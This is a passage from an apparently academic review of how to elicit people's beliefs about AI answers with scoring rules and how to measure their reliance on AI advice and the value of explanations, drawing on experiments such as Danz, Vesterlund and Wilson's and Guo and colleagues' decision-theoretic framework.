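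The results for logit users rely more on psychology, but Roth and Shi's proof works for any users whose choices change gradually with their payoffs and who come close to the best action on average, even if they don't follow the exact logit formula. Users who make small random slips satisfy both conditions.

Systematic mistakes break one of the two conditions. The user who accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong accepts answers with either of the original badges and averages −0.25, although the figures are perfectly calibrated. Checking everything would average 0.45, so the swap regret is 0.70, and better calibration cannot reduce it. People who sort probabilities into a few fixed categories break the other condition, because their choices change abruptly at the category boundaries.

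None of these papers tests its assumptions on people. The most doubtful assumption is probably that precision keeps rising with √T, since a longer record of forecasts gives a user no obvious reason to make fewer mistakes. An experiment could check this by giving people a long series of decisions with known payoffs and estimating β separately for the early and late rounds. It could also give two groups almost identical payoffs to test whether their choices stay close, which is the property that the theorems for high-dimensional forecasts use.

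## Eliciting beliefs from people who do not maximise expected score

Evaluators often can't tell from choices alone whether someone holds a mistaken belief or has misjudged the stakes, so they also ask people how likely an AI answer is to be right and pay them by a proper score. Someone who cares only about their average payment then does best by reporting honestly, provided they have a single probability in mind and no other stake in the answer. Someone who earns a separate bonus when the answer is right, for example, can insure against a wrong answer by reporting a lower probability. Paying for one response picked at random largely removes that motive, but not an aversion to risk.

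### How risk aversion changes the report

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example that carries over directly to AI answers. Someone reports a probability r and receives

s(r, y) = 100[1 − (r − y)²] points,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. If they believe 75% and say so, they get 93.75 points for a right answer and 43.75 for a wrong one, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% brings a certain 75. A sufficiently risk-averse person prefers the certain 75, and a mildly risk-averse one settles somewhere in between.

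To find where, let p be the true belief and u(z) the person's utility from z points. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(s(r, 1))/u′(s(r, 0)).

When r is above one half, the payment is higher if the answer is right, so an extra point matters less in that case. The last ratio is then below 1, and the reported odds are lower than the true odds. With exponential utility, u(z) = −exp(−ρz/100), where ρ measures risk aversion, the equation becomes

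log[r/(1 − r)] = log[p/(1 − p)] − ρ(2r − 1).

A person with ρ = 1 values an even chance of 100 points or nothing at 38 points. Their best reports are:

| True belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 55% | 53% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 77% |
| 95% | 90% |

A user who reports a different probability from the one they believe can mislead an evaluator. When an answer is more than 92.5% likely to be right, the ideal user in the running example accepts it without checking. Someone who believes 95%, reports 90% and accepts the answer has acted correctly, but an evaluator relying on the report would record a failure to check.

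A small misreport barely lowers a person's average score. Reporting a probability that differs from their belief by d loses 100d² points on average, so someone who believes 75% but reports 68% loses only about half a point.

### Adjusting for measured risk attitudes

If the evaluator knows the person's utility function, the evaluator can pay the amount whose utility equals the score. For the person with ρ = 1, an honest report of 75% would then pay 90 or 32 points instead of 94 or 44, and a report of 50% would pay 64 for certain instead of 75. The person values the honest report at 72 points, which is more than 64, so they have no reason to choose the safe report.

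Another approach, used in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), keeps the original payments and corrects the reports afterwards. The evaluator first asks about events with known probabilities. If someone reports 68% for an event with a known probability of 75%, the evaluator reads their later reports of 68% as 75%. This can also handle departures from expected utility, but it requires a response curve for every participant. It assumes that people distort their beliefs about AI answers in the same way as known probabilities, and that different beliefs lead to different reports. The second assumption fails for someone who says 50% whenever they are unsure, and no correction can recover their beliefs.

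Liu and Saona's paper, from November 2026, describes every rule that is proper for a person with exponential utility and a known ρ. On a payment scale from 0 to 1, these rules have the form

s(r, y) = −(1/ρ) log[K(r) + K′(r)(y − r)],

where K is a positive concave curve, one that never bends upwards, and K′ is its slope. This mirrors the tangent construction for ordinary proper scores.

They also identify the rules that are proper for every degree of risk aversion. Apart from reports of complete certainty, such a rule either pays the same whatever the person reports, or pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome they called more likely happens and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. It therefore reveals at most which side of 50% the belief is on. This is because an extremely risk-averse person considers only the lower of the two possible payments. If one report had a higher minimum payment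 than the others, this person would choose it whatever they believed.

### Paying in chances of a prize

That limit applies to fixed payments. An evaluator can avoid it by paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the general principle, which works with any bounded proper score. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, compare the prediction error with a random number and award the prize if the error is smaller. With squared error and a random number between 0 and 1, the overall chance of winning is

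1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

which is highest at r = p. Since there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers the larger one should maximise this chance, however risk-averse they are.

The rule still assumes that people combine two layers of chance correctly: whether the answer is right, and whether they win in each case. For someone who believes 80%, the choices look like this:

| Report | Chance of winning if right | Chance of winning if wrong | Overall |
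|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Early evidence was mostly favourable. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) describes an experiment in which people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under the quadratic score. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found that paying in lottery tickets made people behave as if they were risk-neutral when stating probabilities, although a 1999 experiment had found that the procedure did not work as intended.

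### What people do when they see the incentives

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized rule on a question with a known answer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh were told that a computer would pick a red urn or a blue urn, and that the chance of red was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then stated how likely red was, for a chance to win $8. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the best chance of winning should have repeated the figure they were given.

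Each group had about 60 students and faced the same payment rule. Danz and colleagues told all of them that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, and varied only what else they knew. They counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false:

| What students knew about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports, stated chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|
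| Winning chances on screen, with feedback | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| How the draw worked, but no figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the exact incentives for honesty thus roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Another group started without these figures but saw, after each round, the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

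When the stated chance was not 50%, the students who saw the figures moved 28% of their reports towards 50% and 17% towards the nearer extreme, a difference just short of conventional significance. Logit response would not predict this difference, because overstating and understating by the same amount reduce the chance of winning equally. Several students explained that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of winning whatever happened. The calculator helped, which suggests that part of the problem was combining the two layers of chance, but many people who had it still misreported.

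Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without asking about beliefs, with a known 20% or 30% probability that the first of each pair would count. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and they again tended towards pairs with similar chances. This is hard to attribute to confusion about what a "belief" is.

The researchers propose two tests of behavioural incentive compatibility, meaning that a rule encourages honesty in practice as well as in theory. The first is whether telling people about the incentives makes their reports more truthful. The second is whether most people offered the incentives alone choose the option that is best in theory. The binarized rule fails both tests. Its mathematics is correct but predicts only the reports of people who maximise their overall chance of winning.

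In a follow-up with the quadratic score, false reports away from 50% rose from 25.6% to 39.2% when people saw the incentives. Measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported in either the original experiment or the follow-up, so a correction based only on risk attitudes could miss much of the problem. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, without testing new participants.

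Reporting a known chance is also unusually easy. When the students had to update their beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn, the effect was smaller but in the same direction. In the group with full information, 33% of reports were more than 15 points from the correct figure, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other conditions.

Bias of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition with 142 participants. When participants were not shown the incentive figures, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. The gap fell to 4 points and was no longer significant when the figures were shown. Danz and colleagues tried to recover the original result by correcting the biased reports, but could not. The same bias could hide a real difference in a study comparing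 users' confidence in two AI systems.

### Incentives to look harder

A proper score can still give people little reason to form a better belief. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and a person who reads an answer closely can learn whether it is 75% or 25% likely to be right. Under the quadratic score above, reading closely raises the expected payment from 75 to 81.25 points. A risk-neutral person will read closely only if they would do so for less than 6.25 points. With ρ = 1, the limit falls to about 4.5 points.

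A simple bet could replace the score, paying 100 points for correctly saying whether the answer is right and nothing otherwise. Reading the answer is then worth 25 points to the risk-neutral person and 26 to the risk-averse one, though the second figure falls towards zero as risk aversion becomes extreme. Liu and Saona prove that, for a given level of risk aversion and payments between 0 and 100 points, no other rule gives a stronger incentive to read.

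When right and wrong answers are not equally common, the best bet sets its threshold at the prior probability that an answer is right. If 75% of answers are right, the person says whether this one is more or less than 75% likely to be right. "More" earns 100 points if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. "Less" earns 100 if it is wrong and 67 if it is right, or 55 for the person with ρ = 1, who values a certain 55 points as highly as a two-thirds chance of 100. The optimal payoffs depend on the prior and on risk aversion, but not on how informative a close reading is.

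Such a bet gives people a strong reason to look once, but no reason to distinguish 80% from 95%. Neyman and colleagues studied the opposite goal of eliciting a precise forecast, using a model in which someone pays for one coin flip after another and decides when to stop. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) devotes a chapter to the problem and compares scoring rules by an "incentivization index".

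An evaluator faces the same problem when asking someone to estimate how often an AI gets tax questions right. The person can look up one answer after another, and the evaluator then uses the quadratic score to pay them according to whether the next answer is right. If they initially think every accuracy rate is equally likely, the first lookup raises their expected payment by 2.8 points and the tenth by only 0.13. Raising the payments helps little because, once the person is doing many lookups, the number they find worthwhile grows with the square root of the payment, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of lookups. So halving the error takes payments about 16 times as large.

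An extra lookup is worth more where the curve of expected scores bends more sharply. For the logarithmic score, this happens near probabilities of 0 and 1, so it gives relatively more reward for refining estimates about systems that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

### Beliefs that are ranges or sentences

Some people have no exact probability to report. A reviewer might think an answer is between 75% and 85% likely to be right. Under an ordinary score, reporting 75% is better if the true figure is 75%, and reporting 85% is better if it is 85%, so the reviewer has no clear best report.

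*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that no score can strictly reward honesty about such ranges if the forecaster knows nothing about how the decision maker will use them. In the running example without checking, accepting this answer is worth between −0.25 and 0.25. A cautious user would go by the lower figure and reject the answer, while a user who averages the two would be indifferent. Telling the forecaster which rule the user follows settles which report is best, but it can also remove the incentive to report the right width. If the user averages the ends, a range of 75% to 85% has the same effect as one of 70% to 90%. Singh and colleagues therefore tell the forecaster only a distribution over possible rules and score the report using one drawn at random.

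This solution is neat in theory, but people who struggled with one pair of winning chances would probably find it even harder to follow a score that depends on a random decision rule.

Asking a language model to grade a written review directly can reward invented criticisms. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier method that turns the text into numbers first. The paper applies this to students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model extracts a list of points from the instructors' reviews, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or does not mention it. A proper score compares these entries with the instructor's view, treating an unmentioned point as a report of the average frequency. Lu and colleagues choose the scores for each point to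 match human grades as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper. The resulting rule fitted those grades better than the earlier method did.

The guarantee assumes that reviewers either know a point for certain or know nothing beyond the average, so it does not cover someone who is 70% sure. With an average of 50%, the simple V-shaped score from the earlier method gives 1 for a correct claim, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for silence. A reviewer who is 70% sure expects 0.7 from a flat assertion, so they have an incentive to leave out their doubt. A reviewer who knows nothing expects 0.5 whether they guess or stay silent, so the score does not deter bluffing.

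The language model can also misread a review. Lu and colleagues call a score ε-approximately proper if no misreport can raise the expected score by more than ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the model misreads a report at most 5% of the time, this shifts any report's expected score by at most 0.05, so ε is at most 0.10. An ε of 0.10 leaves room for large misreports, since under the quadratic score on the same scale, misstating a probability by 30 percentage points lowers the expected score by only 0.09.

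### A simple instruction or an exact incentive

Several studies favour simple elicitation methods. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule produced larger errors than asking people without paying for accuracy, and took more time and effort. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method also reduced accuracy, though by less. In this method, a computer draws a random chance of winning. Participants get that chance if it exceeds their stated probability, and otherwise win if the event happens. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that explaining its incentives increased false reports. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021) warns that complex methods can bias reports about as seriously as unpaid questions do.

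Other evidence supports payment. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid methods outperformed unpaid ones, and proper rules outperformed improper ones. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found no difference in average accuracy between paid rules and a flat fee when people had to report known probabilities. But people on the flat fee more often reported a probability of exactly 50%, and less-educated participants were more accurate with incentives. Payment may matter most when forming a belief takes effort, as it usually does when judging an AI answer. Experiments with known probabilities are a poor test of this.

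The best results in Danz and colleagues' experiment came from participants who were paid using a proper scoring rule and truthfully told that accuracy would give them the best chance of winning. Only one of these 60 people asked to see the details afterwards. The researchers are still uneasy about an incentive that works best when people don't know what it is. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

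For most evaluations of AI answers, a sensible compromise is to pay participants by the binarized rule and tell them, truthfully, that honest reports give them the best chance of winning. Evaluators would describe the draw briefly and provide the figures on request. Participants can learn whether each answer was right without seeing what their report earned. A few questions with known probabilities would show how often participants still misreport.

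Often the evaluator doesn't need an exact probability. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief exceeds the cutoff that matters. In the running example, the cutoff without checking is 80%, so the evaluator could let people choose between winning a prize if the AI's answer is right and winning it with an 80% chance. Someone who believes the answer is 90% likely to be right lowers their chance of winning by ten percentage points if they choose the 80% chance, whereas misreporting their belief by ten points under the binarized rule lowers it by only one.

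## Measuring people's decisions against an ideal user

An evaluator who knows what people believed and what they chose still needs a standard for judging their choices. Outcomes alone are a poor standard, because even an ideal user accepts some wrong answers, and someone with no time to check who accepts an answer with a 55% chance of being right is only lucky if it turns out to be right. Comparing people with an ideal user who has the same information avoids this problem, but only if the task in the experiment has a best response.

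### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that a study can claim people decide badly only if its participants know the possible actions and states, and what each combination is worth. Participants must also have enough information to work out how likely each state is. The signal can give this probability directly, or participants can learn the base rate and how signals relate to states, for example from a set of solved cases.

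For example, in an imaginary experiment on booking flights, participants see details of 20 flights, an AI's prediction of whether each will be delayed, and a figure described as "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they lose $0.50 of a $10 payment for each bad booking decision. Participants who also see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

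However, nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure holds separately for predicted delays. Suppose the AI makes 100 predictions with 70% confidence. It predicts that 80 flights will be on time and 20 will be delayed, and it is right about 62 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. The figure is accurate overall, but 12 of the 20 flights with predicted delays leave on time. The best response to a predicted delay is therefore to book, but participants cannot know that. Giving them the probability that the particular prediction they see is right would solve the problem.

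An experiment can also have a best response and still not be useful. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, participants see an election forecast and choose whether to vote for a candidate. They earn 25 cents if the candidate wins, but voting costs nothing and doesn't affect the simulated result, so both choices are equally good. Charging 25 cents to vote would make never voting the best response, but the experiment would then measure how many people had misunderstood it.

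Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. The framework applied to 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these, in at least one condition, gave participants enough information to identify the best response. An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), reports that only seven did so in every condition, and that four gave too little detail to tell. It also reports that in 25 of the 39, researchers judged participants by a different rule from the one used to pay them. Some experiments told participants how accurate the AI had been on test data and then showed them cases on which its accuracy differed.

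The percentages are approximate because two authors divided the papers between them and discussed only the difficult ones together. Even so, a randomised comparison in these experiments can still show that access to an AI raised accuracy, though not that people without the AI decided badly given what they knew.

If researchers rely on what participants already know about flights instead of telling them everything, the experiment also tests whether participants' prior beliefs match the researchers' data. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording what participants would have answered by themselves and treating those answers as part of the information available.

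### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. This standard penalises people for bad luck, and it can also produce contradictory diagnoses. If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, but if most of their errors come from accepting its wrong answers, they also seem to rely on it too much.

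Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's first answer).

This method compares the user with an ideal user who must choose between the same two answers. The rational baseline, R₀, is the payoff from always following whichever source is better on average. The rational benchmark, R, is the payoff from choosing the better source in each case, using all the information displayed. The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that combining the two sources can add to the baseline payoff.

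A further benchmark, R_m(γ), is the best payoff for an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did. This ideal user ranks the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage and follows the AI from the top of the list until the quota runs out. If the real user's average payoff is B, then

reliance loss = (R − R_m(γ))/Δ and discrimination loss = (R_m(γ) − B)/Δ.

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong cases.

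Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty questions are calculations, and the AI is right on 40 of them. The other fifty are about the user's home town, and the AI is right on 20. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. The ideal user follows it only on calculations and gets 70, so Δ is 10.

| User | Follows AI on calculations | Follows AI on local questions | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
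|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusting | 40 | 30 | 58 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Always follows the AI | 50 | 50 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |

The trusting user follows the AI in 70% of disagreements. An ideal user who had to follow it equally often would do so on every calculation and on 20 local questions, and would get 66 answers right. The trusting user therefore loses four right answers by relying on the AI too much and another eight by relying on it in the wrong cases.

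The coin-tosser has a perfect reliance level and the worst result. The user who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because following it every time leaves no choice about which cases to follow it in. A low discrimination loss is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the user follows the AI in some cases and not in others. Even the ideal user follows 10 wrong answers and overrides 20 right ones, which would count as 30 errors of reliance under the usual standard.

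### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from three published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that they would have scored higher in every condition by always following it. Even an ideal user would have gained little from also seeing people's own answers, so a human-AI team could hardly have outperformed the AI.

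Showing people a heatmap of influential words or a statement of the AI's overall accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but the accuracy statement led to lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people tell when the AI was the better source. Because the accuracy figure is the same for every review, it could only have done this in combination with people's sense of how sure they were of their own judgments.

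In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between them and the ideal user came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Information about which questions the AI tends to get wrong might address that problem, but a general warning about its accuracy would not.

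In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. They also report that people did better when stating a probability than when giving a yes-or-no prediction. Part of this difference comes from the squared-error score, under which people who are unsure lose points on average by answering yes or no. It is more telling that people with the AI outperformed unaided people on the probability task but not on the yes-or-no task.

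This experiment also points to a limitation, since measuring the reliance level requires asking users for a first answer, which may change how they use the AI. The framework also does not cover estimates such as prices, where people can settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. A high discrimination loss does not show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

### Three values of an explanation

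Reliance loss and discrimination loss describe how people use an AI's answer. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues ask how much an explanation of the answer could add and how much it does add. They define three quantities:

| Value | Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R_X − R₀ | Cases with known outcomes |
| Human-complementary | R_X − R_A | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation |
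| Behavioural | B_with − B_without | An experiment that assigns the explanation at random |

R_X is the payoff of an ideal user who sees the whole input, such as an X-ray or a review. R₀ is now the payoff of an ideal user who knows only the base rate. R_A is the payoff of an ideal user who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. R_A measures how much information those decisions contain, not how good they are. If someone labelled every fake review as genuine and every genuine one as fake, an ideal user could reverse their answers and get everything right.

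The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation at all. This follows from the result mentioned earlier, that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal user. Let x be the input, ŷ the prediction and z = E(x, ŷ) the explanation. Anyone who has x and ŷ can produce z by applying E, so seeing all three is a garbling of seeing the first two. Discarding z turns the three back into the two, so the reverse is also true. By Blackwell's theorem, each set of signals is then at least as valuable as the other, and they must be equally valuable. In terms of beliefs,

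π(θ | x, ŷ, z) = π(θ | x, ŷ),

so the explanation never changes the best action.

If x includes everything the AI used, then by the same argument the prediction is worthless to an ideal user too. An ideal user who sees the X-ray does not need the AI, because they already know how every possible X-ray relates to the disease. Only a bounded user can therefore gain from such an explanation. The proof does not cover explanations that draw on other information, such as a quotation from a document the user has not seen, which could help even an ideal user.

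Guo and colleagues' medical example is the decision whether to perform a biopsy after a chest X-ray. The biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so an explanation could help. Four kinds of explanation conveyed much less than this value on their own, although showing similar cases conveyed more than highlighting influential parts of the image.

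The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions captured almost none of the available value. But the researchers generated these decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' written reports, so the result may reflect the rule more than the radiologists.

For the behavioural value, Guo and colleagues returned to the hotel-review experiment and to another of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, judging whether product reviews were positive. The gains in accuracy were:

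| Task and explanation | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, influential words highlighted | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews, similar reviews shown | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotel reviews, random words highlighted | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews, four kinds of explanation | 0.00 to 0.01 | all within −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Beer reviews, four kinds of explanation | −0.02 to 0.00 | all within −0.03 to 0.01 |

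The explanations of product reviews added almost no information beyond what people's unaided decisions already reflected. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study without explanations. In the hotel task, people were poor at spotting fakes on their own, so their decisions had much more room to improve.

Random highlighting helped participants even though random words contain no information about why the AI made its prediction. Lai and Tan had found that people accepted the AI's answers more often with random highlighting than with the answer alone. Since the AI was far better than the participants, anything that made them more willing to follow it would have raised their accuracy. Most of the benefit of the real highlights may also have come from this greater willingness. A behavioural value therefore shows that an explanation helped, but a control condition such as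 random highlighting is needed to tell whether its content helped.

The framework also applies to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Guo and colleagues trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and the task was to tell which of the two had produced a text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features. Each explanation listed and described the one to five most important features. The theoretic value rose up to three features and then levelled off. The language model Qwen3-14B stood in for the human, and its accuracy gains with one to five features were 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04.

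We can infer little about human auditors from these gains. Qwen3-14B had also written the feature descriptions it was given. The prompts also differed, since only the one with features described the model as a security analyst. This difference cannot explain why the gain grew with the number of features, but it could affect the comparison with no features.

### What an AI adds to a user's own judgement

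A companion paper, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, extends the same calculation to any signal. If D is what people decide and V is a signal, such as the AI's prediction, the agent-complementary information value of V is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

It measures how much more an ideal user could earn by seeing V as well as people's decisions.

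In the earlier example of 120 answers, the AI marks each answer "90%" or "60%", and the user, who cannot check the answers, sorts them by whether they look right. Without the AI's figure, the user accepts the answers that look right and averages 0.04. An ideal user who sees both the figure and this user's decision averages 0.46. The figure therefore adds 0.42, although it would add only 0.25 for someone with no impression of their own.

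An instance-level version of the measure shows which answers this value comes from. For answers marked 90%, knowing the figure raises the ideal user's average by 0.83, because the user's first impressions of these answers are misleading. For answers marked 60%, knowing the figure adds nothing. The researchers used this measure to build a new kind of explanation, ILIV-SHAP. SHAP, a standard method, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. ILIV-SHAP instead divides the value that the prediction adds to people's own decisions, and the interface highlights the features that contribute most.

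In a preregistered experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised their estimates with an AI's help. Two of the features had meaningless labels and rescaled values. One AI used all six features, and a second used only the four readable ones. Noise was added to the first AI so that it wouldn't be more accurate than the second. Both had a typical error of about 14%, but the first had a higher complementary value. The first AI reduced people's error by 6.94 percentage points with the new highlights, 5.88 with ordinary SHAP and 5.96 with no explanation.

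The paper also concludes that complementary value identifies the more helpful AI. Across all explanations, the first AI reduced error by 6.24 points and the second by 5.96. This small difference depends entirely on the new highlights, with which the second AI reduced error by only 5.31 points. If the groups were of similar size, the second AI must have averaged about 6.3 in the other two conditions, where the first averaged 5.9. So without the new highlights, the AI with less complementary value seems to have helped more.

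The measure seems more useful for showing how much of the available information people leave unused. Guo and colleagues applied it to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. Paying more attention to flickering faces could have especially helped them.

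Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe such shortfalls with a simple decomposition:

actual gain = value of the AI's information beyond the user's own − behavioural penalty.

The penalty is the payoff a user loses by using the AI's information imperfectly. In the example of 120 answers, a monotone user earns at most 0.375 instead of 0.46, so the penalty is at least 0.08. If the penalty exceeds the added value, the user would do better without the AI.

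Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, the double-counting of shared evidence. Suppose a user gives an answer a 70% chance of being right and the AI, working from exactly the same evidence, also says 70%. The AI's estimate adds no information, but if right and wrong answers are equally common, a user who combines the two figures as though they were independent gets 84%. If the user can't check the answer, they now accept one they would have rejected at 70%, and lose 0.5 on average.

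In Amin and colleagues' model, the effect of a better AI depends on how much of its information the user already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. With high overlap, an AI-assisted person is never the best choice, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. If people never learn to use the AI better, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice in every case. These results come from a model with one specific bias, but they give a reason to measure overlap before giving people an AI's advice.

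### Does an explanation have to make an answer verifiable?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a simpler test for explanations, arguing that they are useful only to the extent that they let a person check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds. Highlighting the words that most influenced a prediction doesn't let the user check it this way, because a wrong prediction can rest on reasonable-looking words. Even in the maze, the explanation may only be able to confirm the AI's answer, because a faulty route doesn't show that no other route exists.

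Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five where explanations allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, which include the law school questions, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the outcomes had been published.

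Guo and colleagues reject the claim because, in their view, verifiability corresponds to usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the state. An explanation can also help people make better use of what they already see, or show them that the AI is unreliable so that they rely on their own knowledge.

Part of the disagreement comes from different measures of success. Fok and Weld ask whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, while Guo and colleagues ask whether people do better with the explanation than without it. The hotel-review experiment is therefore a failure by the first measure and a gain of up to 0.10 by the second. Fok and Weld had already suggested that such gains might come from people blindly trusting a superior AI. The gain from random highlighting supports their suspicion, so the experiment is a weak counterexample.

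The theoretical objection is stronger. Suppose the user in the example of 100 disagreements does not know where the AI is weak. An explanation that revealed only that the AI is unreliable on local questions would raise the number of right answers to 70, compared with 60 for the AI alone and 40 for the user alone, without showing whether any particular answer was right.

Fok and Weld could reply that such an explanation allows partial verification, since they describe verifiability as a spectrum. But if anything that changes the chance that an answer is right counts as partial verification, the theory amounts to little more than the claim that explanations must be informative. To keep the theory testable, researchers would have to measure verifiability in advance, for instance by how quickly and accurately people detect an AI's errors with each explanation. They could then test whether this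 measure predicts the gain in a separate experiment.

An explanation can also be informative without helping people much. In the book-review task, one kind of explanation by itself conveyed about half of the theoretic value but improved accuracy by only 0.01. People could already read the review and tell whether it was positive. By contrast, a route drawn through a maze helps because finding the route takes much more effort than following it.

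### Estimating the ideal user's payoff

All these measures require an estimate of what an ideal user would earn, which is difficult when the input is a text or an image. If every review in the data is different, an ideal user who treats the data as the true distribution appears to know the right answer every time, just as a perfect forecaster looked miscalibrated when no forecast occurred twice.

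The error can distort the diagnosis as well as the benchmark. If each of the 100 disagreements looks unique, the estimated benchmark rises from 70 to 100 right answers, and the ideal reliance level from 50% to 60%. The trusting user then appears to lose 10 answers instead of 4 through excessive reliance, and 32 instead of 8 through poor discrimination.

Guo and colleagues (2024) treat this inflated figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar inputs, which is a form of garbling, and calculate the best action for each group. They use cross-validation, which tests the chosen actions on data held back from the calculation, to make sure the groups are not too small. Both methods led to the same conclusions about the three experiments, including that poor discrimination was the main problem on the law school questions.

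*Explanations are a Means to an End* uses a similar method and accepts a grouping only if the ideal user's payoff is nearly the same on the training and test data. Some of its estimates still look high. In the hotel task, people's unaided decisions were worth about 0.1, reported as a fifth of the theoretic value, so the theoretic value is about 0.5. Since half of the reviews were fake, the benchmark would be close to 100% accuracy, though this is a rough calculation from rounded figures.

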